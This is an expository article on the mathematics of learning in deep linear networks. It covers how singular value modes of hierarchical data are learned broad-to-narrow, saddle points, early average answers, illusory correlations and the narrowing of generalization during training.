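$$\lambda_l = P\sum_{k=l}^{D-1}\frac{q_k-q_{k-1}}{M_k}, \qquad q_{-1}=0.$$

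Level 0 is the mode in which all items are alike, level 1 is the split just below the root, and so on. With $N$ features, a mode at level $l$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_l$ has singular value $\sqrt{N\lambda_l}$. For the four items, the eigenvalues are 2.46, 0.82, 0.36 and 0.36. Saxe and colleagues used this tree in a 2013 simulation with 10,000 features, for which the formula gives singular values of about 157, 91 and 60.

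The 2013 paper and both versions of the supplement misprint the formula, with $l$ in place of $k$ inside the sum. The misprinted formula gives 4.92, 0.92, 0.36 and 0.36, which can't be right because the eigenvalues must add up to 4, the number of items.

Closely related items overlap more than distant ones, so every term in the correct sum is positive. The sum for a broad level contains all the terms for the narrower levels and at least one more, which is why the strengths always fall from the top of the tree to the bottom. A feature that only the canary has is still more common among animals than among plants, so it also adds to the broad distinction. The broad distinction is therefore stronger even when more than twice as many features belong to a single item as separate the animals from the plants.

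The derivation assumes an unlimited number of features, but Saxe and colleagues found close agreement with only 200. Their tree had six levels and 32 items, and the formula gives it singular values from about 36 at the top to 8 at the bottom.

### When the middle of the tree is strongest

Children say "dog" before "animal", and the previous section attributed much of this to how often they hear each word. But frequency probably isn't the whole explanation, because people in experiments with artificial categories often learn the middle level first even when frequencies are tightly controlled. Saxe and colleagues proposed that a property of the data, negative similarity between the middle-level categories, could give that level an advantage.

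A toy dataset might contain eight items: two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. Each item has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.6 to the other item of its kind and 0.1 to any item across the animal–plant divide. The table gives the eigenvalues for a positive and a negative value of the remaining similarity, which is between a bird and a fish or between a tree and a flower. A negative similarity means that the two items have opposite values for more features than they share.

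| Mode | Similarity 0.3 | Similarity −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All items alike | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Animal versus plant | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Bird versus fish, tree versus flower | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Two items of one kind | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Making birds and fish less alike is enough to move the middle level from third place to first. It weakens the animal–plant split, because birds and fish are on the same side of it, and strengthens the bird–fish split, because they are on opposite sides. The narrowest splits stay the same. If the two birds had strongly opposed features instead, the distinctions between individual species could become the strongest.

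By the formula for $\lambda_l$, the middle splits overtake the broad one only if a bird is less similar to a fish than to a tree, which is hard to believe of living things in general. It might be true of the few features that people attend to when they name things, but Saxe and colleagues support the proposal with constructed similarity tables, not measurements of real categories.

### Categories hidden in noise

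Real categories also compete with a great many facts that have no structure. Saxe and colleagues asked how large and how consistent a category must be to stand out. Their dataset has $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features, and the category covers $K_o$ of the items and $K_f$ of the features. Within the category, an item has a feature with probability $p$. Everywhere else the probability is a lower number, $q$. They define the coherence of the category as

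$$C = \mathrm{SNR}\times\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR}=\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the gap between the two probabilities with the random variation in the background. Category size affects coherence only through the product $K_oK_f$, so 20 items with 80 features in common are as coherent as 40 items with 40.

In very large tables, one mode lines up with the category only when $C$ is above 1, and the match improves as $C$ increases. At or below this sharp threshold, the modes are unrelated to the category, so a linear network that learns those modes can't find the category.

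Saxe and colleagues give the example of a category of 40 items and 40 features hidden among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, taking up a thousandth of the table. At an SNR of 1 (for instance, with $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.1$), its coherence is 1.26. They say that such a category "can be easily learned", but this overstates the result. The formulas in their supplement give a match of only 0.48 for the items and 0.43 for the features, where 1 is perfect. With $p = 0.9$ and $q$ unchanged, coherence rises to 9.0 and the matches to 0.95 and 0.93.

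For tables with several levels of categories, Saxe and colleagues define the coherence of a distinction as its singular value, so coherence depends on every item and feature in the dataset.

### Data that are not trees

The SVD works on any table, so the same method gives the strengths for data with other structures. Saxe and colleagues placed items on a graph and generated features so that neighbouring items tended to have similar values.

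The simplest graph had three separate clusters, of four, three and two items. Each cluster has a mode for the features its members share, and the eigenvalues of these modes are about 12.8, 12.0 and 10.7 on a common scale. The modes that distinguish members of the same cluster have an eigenvalue of only 0.24 each. In this model, a cluster's shared features are always stronger than the differences between its members, and they are somewhat stronger in larger clusters.

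Another graph was a ring of 20 items, each linked to its two neighbours. Its modes are waves around the ring. After the constant mode, the strongest wave divides the ring into halves, the next into quarters, and the weakest alternates from each item to the next. The eigenvalues fall from 11.1 for the constant mode to 6.3, 2.8 and eventually 0.35. The broad-to-narrow order of strengths therefore appears even in data without categories, as long as similarity falls with distance.

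Saxe and colleagues also tried a strict ranking of nine items, like a dominance hierarchy among animals. Each feature applies to every item at or below a certain rank. The item vectors then encode the order of the ranks.

Some features, such as male and female, cut across a category tree. Saxe and colleagues built a table with a male and a female of each of four species and 13 features, including one for each sex. Leaving out a common factor, the squared singular values are 20.84 for the average, 8.84 for animal versus plant, 4.84 for each split between two species, and 4 for male versus female. Male versus female comes last only because they gave the species features a value of 1.1 instead of 1. With 1, the species splits would also have been 4. If each sex had three features instead of one, male versus female would have been 12, stronger than animal versus plant.

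A cross-cutting feature can also change the other modes. Suppose that the canary and the rose in the four-item table are both brightly coloured. The animal versus plant mode keeps its squared singular value of 3, but canary versus salmon and oak versus rose disappear as separate modes because they had equal strength and the new feature links them. Two new modes replace them. One separates the two bright items from the two dull ones and has a squared singular value of 1.84. The other has a squared singular value of 1 and groups the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose. The salmon's position therefore changes even though its own features stay the same.

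Real data contain a lot of this structure. McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe, in *A Critique of Pure Hierarchy*, analysed people's ratings of 50 mammals on 85 properties. A clustering program grouped the weasel with the squirrel, the rat and other small mammals, but the weasel was almost as similar to the fox and some other predators. A tree can't represent both resemblances because it puts the weasel in only one place. In a related study by Jeremy Glick, people judged a mammal and a bird more similar if they were alike in size or ferocity, although mammals and birds belong to different branches.

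A clustering program produces a tree from any data, including the hidden representations that Rogers and McClelland clustered in their simulations. McClelland and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two small tables, each containing two mammals and two birds. In one table, each pair consists of a predator and a prey animal. In the other, the feature that separates the two mammals is unrelated to the one that separates the two birds. Clustering gives the same tree for both tables, but the SVD gives a single predator–prey mode for the first and two separate narrow modes for the second.

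The modes of natural data are harder to name. To get modes for the mammals that were easier to interpret, McClelland and colleagues had to use a variant of the method that favours modes with few features. These modes separated aquatic from land animals, large from small, predators from prey, and primates from other mammals. However, a deep linear network learns the ordinary modes, not these.

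## Why networks with a hidden layer learn strong distinctions first

A shallow network learns all the modes of a table at about the same time, whatever their strengths, so the order must come from how two layers of weights change together. Saxe and colleagues first gave the exact solution in their 2013 conference paper, without the derivation. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gave the derivation later that year, but was mostly about training very deep networks quickly. The 2018 paper, published in PNAS in 2019, applied the solution to concept learning.

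### From single corrections to one equation

When the network receives an item $x$ with correct features $y$, gradient descent changes the two sets of weights by

$$\Delta W_1 = \lambda\, W_2^T (y-\hat y)\,x^T, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \lambda\, (y-\hat y)\,h^T,$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate. If $\lambda$ is small, the weights hardly change during one epoch, so you can add up the corrections for all the items as if the weights had stayed still. With one-hot inputs the sum is

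$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^T\,(Y - W_2W_1), \qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt} = (Y - W_2W_1)\,W_1^T.$$

Here $Y$ is the table of items and features, $W_2W_1$ is the network's current version of that table, and $t$ counts epochs. The constant $\tau$ is $1/\lambda$, so at a learning rate of 0.01 one $\tau$ lasts 100 epochs. (The three papers print three different formulas for $\tau$, partly because some add over the items and others average.)

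Both equations contain the remaining error, $Y - W_2W_1$, and each also contains the weights of the other layer. A shallow network has only one set of weights, $W_s$, and its equation is $\tau\, dW_s/dt = Y - W_s$.

### Separating the modes

The two equations tie all 176 weights of the four-item network together. To untangle them, look at what each layer does with one mode at a time. Mode $\alpha$ has an item vector $v^\alpha$, a feature vector $u^\alpha$ and a singular value $s_\alpha$, all of which come from the table. Define

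$$c^\alpha = W_1 v^\alpha, \qquad d^\alpha = W_2^T u^\alpha.$$

$c^\alpha$ and $d^\alpha$ are each a list of 16 numbers, one per hidden unit. $c^\alpha$ gives the hidden activity that the item vector produces, and $d^\alpha$ gives how strongly each hidden unit drives the feature vector. Their dot product, $c^\alpha\cdot d^\alpha$, is how strongly the network currently represents the mode. Training is complete when this product equals $s_\alpha$ for every mode and no mode drives another mode's features.

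These lists describe the same weights in rotated coordinates, so no information is lost. Multiplying the equation for $W_1$ by $v^\alpha$ gives

$$\tau\frac{dc^\alpha}{dt} = (s_\alpha - c^\alpha\!\cdot d^\alpha)\,d^\alpha \;-\; \sum_{\gamma\neq\alpha}(c^\alpha\!\cdot d^\gamma)\,d^\gamma,$$

and $d^\alpha$ follows the same equation with the letters swapped. Saxe and colleagues describe the first term as cooperation, because the two lists for one mode pull each other into line and make each other longer. The sum is competition between modes. It differs from zero only when the hidden activity for one mode also drives the features of another, for instance when the animal–plant pattern switches on features that separate the canary from the salmon. The sum then pushes the overlap down.

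Now suppose that each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the directions of the others. The competition terms are then zero. They also stay zero, because the cooperation term only lengthens or shortens each list along its own direction. Two single numbers, $c$ and $d$, now describe each mode completely:

$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s-cd), \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s-cd).$$

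One more step reduces the pair to a single number. The quantity $c^2-d^2$ never changes during training, since $c^2$ and $d^2$ grow at the same rate. If both numbers start close to zero, they therefore remain nearly equal. Write $a = cd$ for the strength of the mode and set $c = d$. The product rule gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{(c^2+d^2)(s-a)}{\tau} = \frac{2a(s-a)}{\tau}.$$

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows until it runs out of room. From a starting strength $a_0$, its solution is the S-shaped curve

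$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}.$$

### Slow growth, then fast growth

The equations for $c$ and $d$ explain the shape. The error $s-cd$ is largest at the start, but learning is slow because each layer grows at a rate equal to the error multiplied by the strength of the other layer, which is still small. If $c$ and $d$ both start at 0.01 and $s$ is 2.65, then $c$ initially grows at a rate of only 0.0265 per $\tau$. When both have reached 0.1, the rate is about ten times higher, although the error has hardly changed. Growth in either layer speeds up growth in the other until the mode is nearly complete and little error remains.

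During the slow phase, $a$ grows exponentially at a rate of $2s/\tau$. In the four-item table, this multiplies the strength of the average by about 198 in every $\tau$, that of animal versus plant by 32, and that of each species distinction by 7.4. All the modes start growing at the same time, but the network learns the stronger ones first because small differences in an exponential rate produce large differences in size.

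A mode is half-learned when $a = s/2$, which happens at

$$t_{\text{half}} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right).$$

The next table uses the starting strength from the 2018 simulation, 0.0001. It gives the share of each mode that the network has learned.

| Time | Average ($s$ = 2.65) | Animal versus plant ($s$ = 1.73) | Each species distinction ($s$ = 1) | Every mode, shallow network |
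|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 2τ | 60% | 6% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 3τ | 99.7% | 65% | 4% | 95% |
| 4τ | 100% | 98% | 23% | 98% |
| 5τ | 100% | 100% | 69% | 99% |
| *Half-learned at* | *1.92τ* | *2.82τ* | *4.61τ* | *0.69τ* |

In the shallow network, a mode's strength $b$ follows $\tau\, db/dt = s-b$, where $s$ is its final strength. If it starts from zero, $b = s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$. A stronger mode has more to learn but learns proportionally faster, so all modes reach a given fraction of their final strength at the same time. Learning is fastest at the start, with no slow initial phase.

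The papers usually state the contrast as the time a mode needs to rise from a small strength $\varepsilon$ to within $\varepsilon$ of its final value:

$$t_{\text{deep}} \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}, \qquad t_{\text{shallow}} \approx \tau\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

The factor $1/s$ in the first formula makes the deep network learn stronger modes first. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the deep network takes about 3.8τ to learn the average, 5.6τ for animal versus plant and 9.2τ for the species. The shallow network takes 10.2τ, 9.8τ and 9.2τ for the same three modes. Its strongest mode, the average, finishes last by this measure because getting within a fixed distance of a larger number takes slightly longer.

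Saxe and colleagues also worked out how long each level of a category tree takes to learn when the features come from branching diffusion. When nodes have many branches, the time is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{M_l/\Delta_l}$, where $M_l$ is the number of nodes at level $l$ and $\Delta_l$ is the extra similarity that items gain from sharing an ancestor at that level. If every node has ten branches and each level adds the same similarity, each level takes about three times as long to learn as the one above it.

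### How the hidden representations split

The same solution gives the hidden representations. Apart from an arbitrary rotation, which differs from one run to the next, the position of item $i$ along the axis for mode $\alpha$ is

$$h_i^\alpha = \sqrt{a_\alpha(t)}\;v_i^\alpha.$$

Each axis stays close to zero length until the network learns its mode, and then lengthens. In the four-item example, the distance between the canary and the oak is $\sqrt{a_2+a_3}$, where $a_2$ is the strength of the animal versus plant distinction and $a_3$ is the strength of a species distinction. The distance between the canary and the salmon is $\sqrt{2a_3}$.

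| Time | Canary to oak | Canary to salmon |
|---|---|---|
| 2τ | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 3τ | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| 4τ | 1.39 | 0.68 |
| End of training | 1.65 | 1.41 |

At 3τ the canary is almost four times as far from the oak as from the salmon. By the end the ratio is only about 1.2, so the tree is much easier to see in the middle of training than in the finished network.

The 2018 paper shows the linear network's plot, computed from this formula, next to Rogers and McClelland's nonlinear simulation. The match between the two plots is only visual, and the two networks learned different datasets.

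Saxe and colleagues had already made a stricter comparison in 2013, training linear and nonlinear networks on the same 1,000 features for 32 items, generated by branching diffusion. The linear network started from small random weights. The nonlinear network's hidden units applied tanh, which is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. They plotted the strength of seven modes over time against the formula, and both networks followed the predicted curves reasonably well, with some delay. The linear network's delay comes from competition between modes, which random starting weights allow. Saxe and colleagues warned that the agreement for the tanh network probably depends on the problem, and that their solutions should become less accurate once a network's units leave the range where their response is nearly straight.

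### Stages and saddle points

Whether learning looks like a series of steps depends on the starting weights. At the midpoint of the S-curve, $a$ rises at a rate of $s^2/2\tau$, and at that speed it would take $2\tau/s$ to go from 0 to $s$. This transition time doesn't depend on $a_0$, but the wait before the transition is longer when $a_0$ is smaller, because $t_{\text{half}}$ contains the logarithm of $s/a_0$.

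If the starting strength in the four-item example falls from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, the three half-learning times roughly double, to 3.67τ, 5.48τ and 9.21τ. The transitions still take about 0.76τ, 1.15τ and 2τ, so the steps look sharper only because the waits between them are longer. As $a_0$ approaches zero, the transition's share of the total time also approaches zero, whereas in a shallow network the transition always takes up nearly all of the time. Saxe and colleagues concluded that a network needs at least one hidden layer to show stage-like transitions of this kind.

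At a starting strength of 0.0001, the stages blur together. The total squared error falls by up to 11 per τ while the network learns the average, and it still falls by about 3 per τ before the network moves on to learning animal versus plant. A plot of the error would show a bend between the two stages but no real plateau. At a starting strength of 0.00000001, the rate between them drops to about 0.4 per τ, and the error visibly levels off near 5.

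The plateaus correspond to saddle points, which are settings of the weights where the loss has no slope in any direction, but where moving in some directions lowers the loss and moving in others raises it or leaves it unchanged. The simplest example is a single mode with $c = d = 0$ and squared error $(s-cd)^2$. Both gradients are zero because each contains the other weight as a factor. Raising both weights together lowers the error, and moving them in opposite directions raises it. A network with weights of exactly zero would stay there forever, and one with weights near zero takes a long time to leave.

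The whole network has a saddle point wherever it has learned some of its modes perfectly and has zero strength on the rest. In the four-item example, the network starts near the saddle with error 12, passes near the one with error 5 and then the one with error 2, and ends at error 0. The canary–salmon and oak–rose modes have equal strength and grow together, so the error falls from 2 to 0 without stopping at 1. At another saddle, the network has learned only canary versus salmon, but training from small weights doesn't go near it because the modes for the average and for animal versus plant grow much faster.

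Gradient descent can't get permanently trapped in a bad solution here, because such linear networks have saddle points but no local minima worse than the best solution, as Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik showed in 1989. The best solution depends on the size of the hidden layer. A network with $n$ hidden units can represent only $n$ modes, and the stable outcome is that it learns the strongest $n$. With two hidden units instead of 16, the four-item network would learn the average and the distinction between animals and plants, but it would never learn to distinguish the canary from the salmon.

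### What the solution assumes

Saxe and colleagues solved the equations under certain conditions. Unless those conditions are stated, it is too strong to call progressive differentiation on hierarchical data "an inevitable consequence of deep learning dynamics", as they do.

The learning rate must be small enough that the weights change little in one epoch. For the equations above, $\lambda$ must be far below $1/s_1$, where $s_1$ is the largest singular value. This limit is 0.38 for the four-item table. The settings that the 2018 supplement lists for its own four-item simulation violate its version of this condition by a factor of about seven. Either the simulation took smaller steps than the supplement implies or one of the printed values is wrong.

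This result assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, as one-hot inputs are. In an appendix, Saxe and colleagues extend it to correlated inputs that vary along the same directions as the modes' item vectors. Each mode still starts to grow at a rate set by $s$, but levels off at $s$ divided by the input variance along its direction. For other kinds of correlation, the modes no longer separate.

The derivation also assumes that the starting weights are balanced between the layers and keep the modes separate. Constructing such weights requires already knowing the SVD of the data, so nobody would choose them in practice. Small random weights satisfy both conditions only approximately, but training improves the match. While the weights are small, the equations reduce to $\tau\, dc/dt = s\,d$ and $\tau\, dd/dt = s\,c$. The sum of the lists $c$ and $d$ therefore grows exponentially and their difference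 shrinks at the same rate, so two lists of random numbers become nearly identical. Saxe and colleagues ran their simulation with 10,000 features ten times, each time from different random weights, and the mode strengths stayed close to the formula's predictions.

Squared error matters because it makes the correction proportional to $Y - W_2W_1$, which gives each mode a fixed target. Under some other losses, such as cross-entropy, the weights can keep growing without limit. The hidden units must also be linear, and the network must start untrained, with small weights. With large starting weights or earlier training on something else, the modes can start coupled or unequal between the layers, and learning can proceed very differently.

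Further hidden layers are not an obstacle if the starting weights are again balanced and separate. With two hidden layers, the strength of a mode follows

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 3a^{4/3}(s-a).$$

With two hidden layers, a mode at a strength of 0.0001 grows about 14 times more slowly than with one, because the error must pass through two small weights instead of one. This makes the steps sharper, but strong modes are still learned first.

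### Proofs for random starting weights

The original papers proved the order for specially prepared weights and showed by simulation that random weights behave similarly. Later work has tried to prove what the simulations showed, usually under the name "saddle-to-saddle" or "incremental" learning. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) classifies the original result as one about diagonal networks, in which each mode has its own channel. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) extended the argument to matrix sensing, in which a network must recover a table from indirect measurements. Its proof follows that of Saxe and colleagues.

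In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied fully random initial weights for a broad class of losses that includes squared error. They multiplied the weights by a factor $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ shrink towards zero. For networks with one or two hidden layers, they proved that training leaves the saddle at zero along the strongest mode and approaches the next saddle, provided that no other mode is equally strong. For deeper networks, they proved only that this happens with probability at least one half. They also found that making the initial weights ten times smaller adds a fixed amount to the escape time with one hidden layer, but multiplies it by ten with two.

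That proof covers only the first step. Jacot and colleagues conjectured that training continues from saddle to saddle, and in an experiment with a table of three modes they saw three plateaus. The later steps are harder to prove because the random starting weights guarantee a good escape direction only from the first saddle. Training might reach the next saddle along a direction that contains nothing of the mode it needs to learn. A little random noise in the weights would remove this problem, but ordinary gradient descent adds none.

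*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why a network that has left one saddle should move towards another. When the strongest mode has outgrown the rest, the weights of all 16 hidden units are nearly proportional to one another. Units with exactly proportional weights stay proportional for the rest of training, so the network behaves as if it had a single hidden unit. It moves towards the best solution that one unit can reach, which is the average of the four items. For a wider network that solution is a saddle, and from there the next mode grows in the same way.

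They also proved how far the strongest mode gets ahead. If the initial random weights have size $\epsilon$, the second mode's part has reached about $\epsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$ by the time the strongest mode is of ordinary size. In the four-item example the exponent is about 0.35, so weights of 0.01 leave the second mode at roughly 0.2. Reducing that to 0.02 would require initial weights of about 0.00001. The stages therefore separate cleanly only if the weights start extremely small or the singular values are far apart. If all the singular values are equal, only the first plateau remains. Zhang and colleagues call their argument for the later steps heuristic.

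*Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) uses an exact formula to prove the step-by-step pattern for a related problem, matrix factorization in which one matrix serves as both layers. Extending the proof to random starting weights also requires a bound on how extreme those weights are likely to be. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for several kinds of linear network, and for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer on particular training data. As of September 2025, it described a proof covering all of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

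## Systematic errors during learning

A network that learns broad distinctions before narrow ones makes predictable mistakes during training. In the four-item network, the oak's output for "can move" rises and then falls back to zero, and a little later the salmon's output for "can fly" does the same.

### The average answer

A network's earliest mistake is to give every item the same answer. Under squared error, the best such answer is the average of the correct outputs, known as the optimal constant solution. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied what makes networks start with this solution.

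The four-item network learns the average first because that mode has a squared singular value of 7, against 3 for animal versus plant. The gap depends entirely on "can grow", the one feature that all four items share. Without that row, both modes have a squared singular value of 3 and the network learns them together. The average then raises the oak's "can move" output by up to 0.5, but the animal-versus-plant mode lowers it by the same amount, so it stays at zero throughout learning while the canary's rises to 1. The network therefore never goes through a period of treating all items alike.

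Bias terms bring that period back. Most practical networks add a trainable constant, called a bias, to each unit's total. Adding biases to the hidden units is equivalent to adding one more input that is always 1, so the canary's input becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the salmon's (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Each input now has an overlap of 2 with itself and 1 with each of the others, which multiplies the squared singular value of the average by 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. For any distinction between items, the extra overlap cancels out. In the full four-item table, the squared singular value therefore rises from 7 to 35 for the average but stays at 3 for animal versus plant. From a starting strength of 0.0001, the network half-learns the average at 0.79τ instead of 1.92τ.

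This happens even if the biases start at zero, as long as training can change them. An output bias works faster still, since its correction doesn't have to pass through any small weights. In the four-item network, this bias would be within 2% of the average after 1τ, when the route through the hidden layer has learned only about 1% of the average.

Rubruck and colleagues proved that the average is the strongest mode if every item has the same total overlap with the whole set, in both inputs and features, and all the overlaps are positive. Items in regular category trees do have equal total overlap. In the tree they used, some overlaps are zero because items on opposite sides share no features, but the network's bias term is still enough to put the average first.

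That tree has eight items with three labels each. Each item shares its top-level label with three others, its middle label with one other, and its bottom label with none. No label applies to every item, so without a bias the average and the broadest split have the same squared singular value, 7. Adding a bias raises the average's squared singular value to 63. The average answer is 0.5 for each top-level label, 0.25 for each middle one and 0.125 for each bottom one.

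To detect this answer, they calculated a correct-rejection score, which measures how close to zero the outputs stay for labels that an item lacks. A perfect network scores 1 at every level, while the average answer scores 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 from top to bottom. Linear networks with bias terms moved towards those three values early in training and then recovered. Networks without bias terms learned the same task without showing this pattern.

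### Image networks

The same thing happened in convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image. Rubruck and colleagues took eight randomly chosen classes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and replaced the usual labels with those of the tree. Their network had three convolutional layers and two further hidden layers, all nonlinear. They trained it ten times from different random weights. Its outputs at first changed in the same way for every digit, and its correct-rejection scores approached the values for the average answer. Its mean output also came close to that answer before moving away. The results were the same with eight classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

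Two further tests used data without a category tree. The first used two digits, one twice as common as the other. The second used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, some much more common than others. In both tests, the network's outputs again moved towards the average answer early in training, under cross-entropy losses as well as squared error. For a while, the network predicts common attributes for faces that lack them and is biased against the rarer class.

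With all bias terms removed, the convolutional network still moved towards the average answer early in training on ordinary MNIST. The researchers suspected that this happened because images of different digits have a lot in common. To test this, they copied each digit class into its own part of a larger image, so that no two classes overlapped, and the early phase disappeared. In ordinary MNIST, one pattern dominates the overlaps between images and has nearly the same value for every image, so it acts like the constant input of 1 that a bias term provides. CIFAR-10 and CelebA gave similar results.

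One-hot inputs remove this overlap, so a toy network with one-hot inputs and no bias terms is likely to spend less time near the average answer than a practical network does.

### People learning the same tree

Rubruck and colleagues also gave the eight-item tree to human learners, using pictures of planets as items and pictures of plants as labels. Ten people trained for about an hour a day on three days. Each day had 176 trials, including 16 control trials. In each trial, a person saw a planet and pressed three buttons to choose its plants. After a mistake, they had to repeat the trial until they got it right. The buttons changed places every time so that people couldn't learn positions instead of plants.

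Early in training, the rate of correct rejections at the top level dropped because people too often chose the plants that belonged to half of the planets. Random guessing would have given the same rate at all three levels. To compare people with networks, the researchers converted each network's outputs into probabilities and used these to draw three labels at random. Linear and convolutional networks with bias terms showed a similar drop, but linear networks without bias terms did not. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

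In the first group, correct rejections differed between levels (F(2,18) = 6.25, p = 0.033), and the difference changed from day to day (F(4,36) = 9.80, p = 0.0056). These tests used daily averages, so the evidence for the initial drop comes from the shape of the curves.

People may have made the same mistake for a different reason. They earned a bonus point for every plant they got right on the first attempt, and someone who knows nothing about a planet earns the most by picking the most common plants. People could have done this deliberately, whereas the network's answers move toward the average because of how its weights change. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the learner or the similarity between the stimuli produces the effect in people.

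### Can a salmon fly?

The average answer is one case of a more general error. Saxe and colleagues use the term "illusory correlation" for a false association that grows during training and then disappears, such as one between salmon and the ability to fly. They compare it to children's mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

The network's output for feature $m$ of item $i$ is the sum of what each mode contributes:

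$$\hat y_{mi}(t) = \sum_\alpha a_\alpha(t)\, u^\alpha_m v^\alpha_i .$$

Three modes contribute to the salmon's "can fly" output, the average and animal versus plant with 0.25 each and canary versus salmon with −0.5. The final sum is zero, but the two positive terms arrive first. With a starting strength of 0.0001, the contributions are:

| Time | Average | Animal versus plant | Canary versus salmon | Output for "can fly" |
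|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2τ | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 3τ | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| 3.5τ | 0.25 | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.43 |
| 4.5τ | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 6τ | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.47 | 0.03 |

If the stages were widely separated, the output would level off at 0.25 and again at 0.5, then drop to zero. Here the stages overlap, so the output peaks near 0.43 and has no flat stretches. Reducing the starting strength to 0.00000001 raises the peak to 0.49 and makes the curve nearly level off around 0.25 on the way up.

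The network's output for each of the 16 zeros in the four-item table rises and then falls, as it does for the salmon's "can fly". The canary's "can swim", the oak's "has petals" and the rose's "has bark" follow exactly the same curve as the salmon's "can fly". The oak's "can move" peaks earlier, at about 0.37, because the animal-versus-plant mode corrects it.

An illusory correlation lasts from the time the network learns the misleading mode until it learns the correcting one. When the two modes' singular values are close, this interval is roughly proportional to the difference between them. In the example, the salmon's "can fly" output stays above 0.25 from about 2.3τ to 4.6τ.

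Gradient descent can make a correct output wrong because it reduces the total error, and the salmon shares its hidden-to-output weights with the other items. While the network learns to distinguish animals from plants, the salmon's squared error on "can fly" rises from 0.0625 to 0.25. Over the same stage, the canary's falls from 0.5625 to 0.25, and the oak's and the rose's each fall from 0.0625 to 0. The total error on this feature therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and the error over all seven features falls from 5 to 2. Each epoch includes a correction that pushes the salmon's output down, but the canary's correction cancels it while the two animals have almost the same hidden representation.

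A shallow network started from zero doesn't make this mistake. All its modes grow in proportion, so the three contributions always add up to zero. The weight from the salmon to "can fly" starts at its correct value, zero, so training never changes it. Saxe and colleagues proved that, from other starting weights, each output moves towards its correct value without turning back.

Their proof assumes one-hot inputs and no bias term. With an output bias, even a shallow network temporarily makes errors, because all four items change the bias but only one item changes each weight. In the four-item case, the salmon's "can fly" output rises to about 0.13 at 0.4τ before the salmon's own weight cancels it. This fits the finding of Rubruck and colleagues that shallow networks with bias terms also move towards the average answer at first but leave it sooner. Those shallow networks resembled the human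 learners more closely than the deep network did.

### New facts spread less widely as training goes on

Ordered learning also affects what a network does with a fact it has only just acquired. Suppose that someone stops the training partway, teaches the network that a pine has some new property, and then checks whether the network extends the property to a rose. Saxe and colleagues analysed the case in which the new fact changes only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output unit, leaving everything else the network has learned intact. The smallest set of weights that gives the correct output of 1 for item $i$ is $h_i/\lVert h_i\rVert^2$, where $h_i$ is the item's hidden representation. For any other item $j$, the new output is then

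$$\hat y_j = \frac{h_j\cdot h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}.$$

The dot product on top is large when the two representations point in the same direction and zero when they are at right angles. An output of 1 means the network extends the property fully to item $j$, and 0 means it doesn't extend it at all.

In the four-item network, with the oak in place of the pine, the formula gives these outputs for the other items:

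| When the network learns the fact about the oak | Output for the rose | Output for the canary or salmon |
|---|---|---|
| 2τ | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 3τ | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| 4τ | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 5τ | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| End of training | 0.37 | 0.14 |

At 2τ the network has learned little except the average, so the four representations are nearly the same and the new property spreads to all the items. By 4τ it spreads mainly to the other plant, and by the end it spreads only weakly, even to that plant. However, if all the modes start at equal strength, the representations are at right angles to one another at first, and the new property doesn't spread to other items until the average has grown.

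Saxe and colleagues connect this narrowing with studies of how children generalize. In these studies, young children who were told that one animal is warm-blooded extended the fact to distantly related animals, while older children extended it only to close relatives. Rogers and McClelland's simulations with the made-up word "queem" had already shown a similar change for facts about what a thing has. The formula adds an explanation that doesn't require relations or nonlinear units.

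The network can also infer a new item's other features from one familiar feature. To learn that an unknown "blick" can move, the network adjusts only the blick's input weights. Its outputs for other features then depend on how closely their hidden representations match that of moving. At the end of training, the four-item network gives the blick 0.5 for flying and 0.5 for swimming, which is a reasonable estimate for an animal given the network's limited training data.

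### Similar errors in language models

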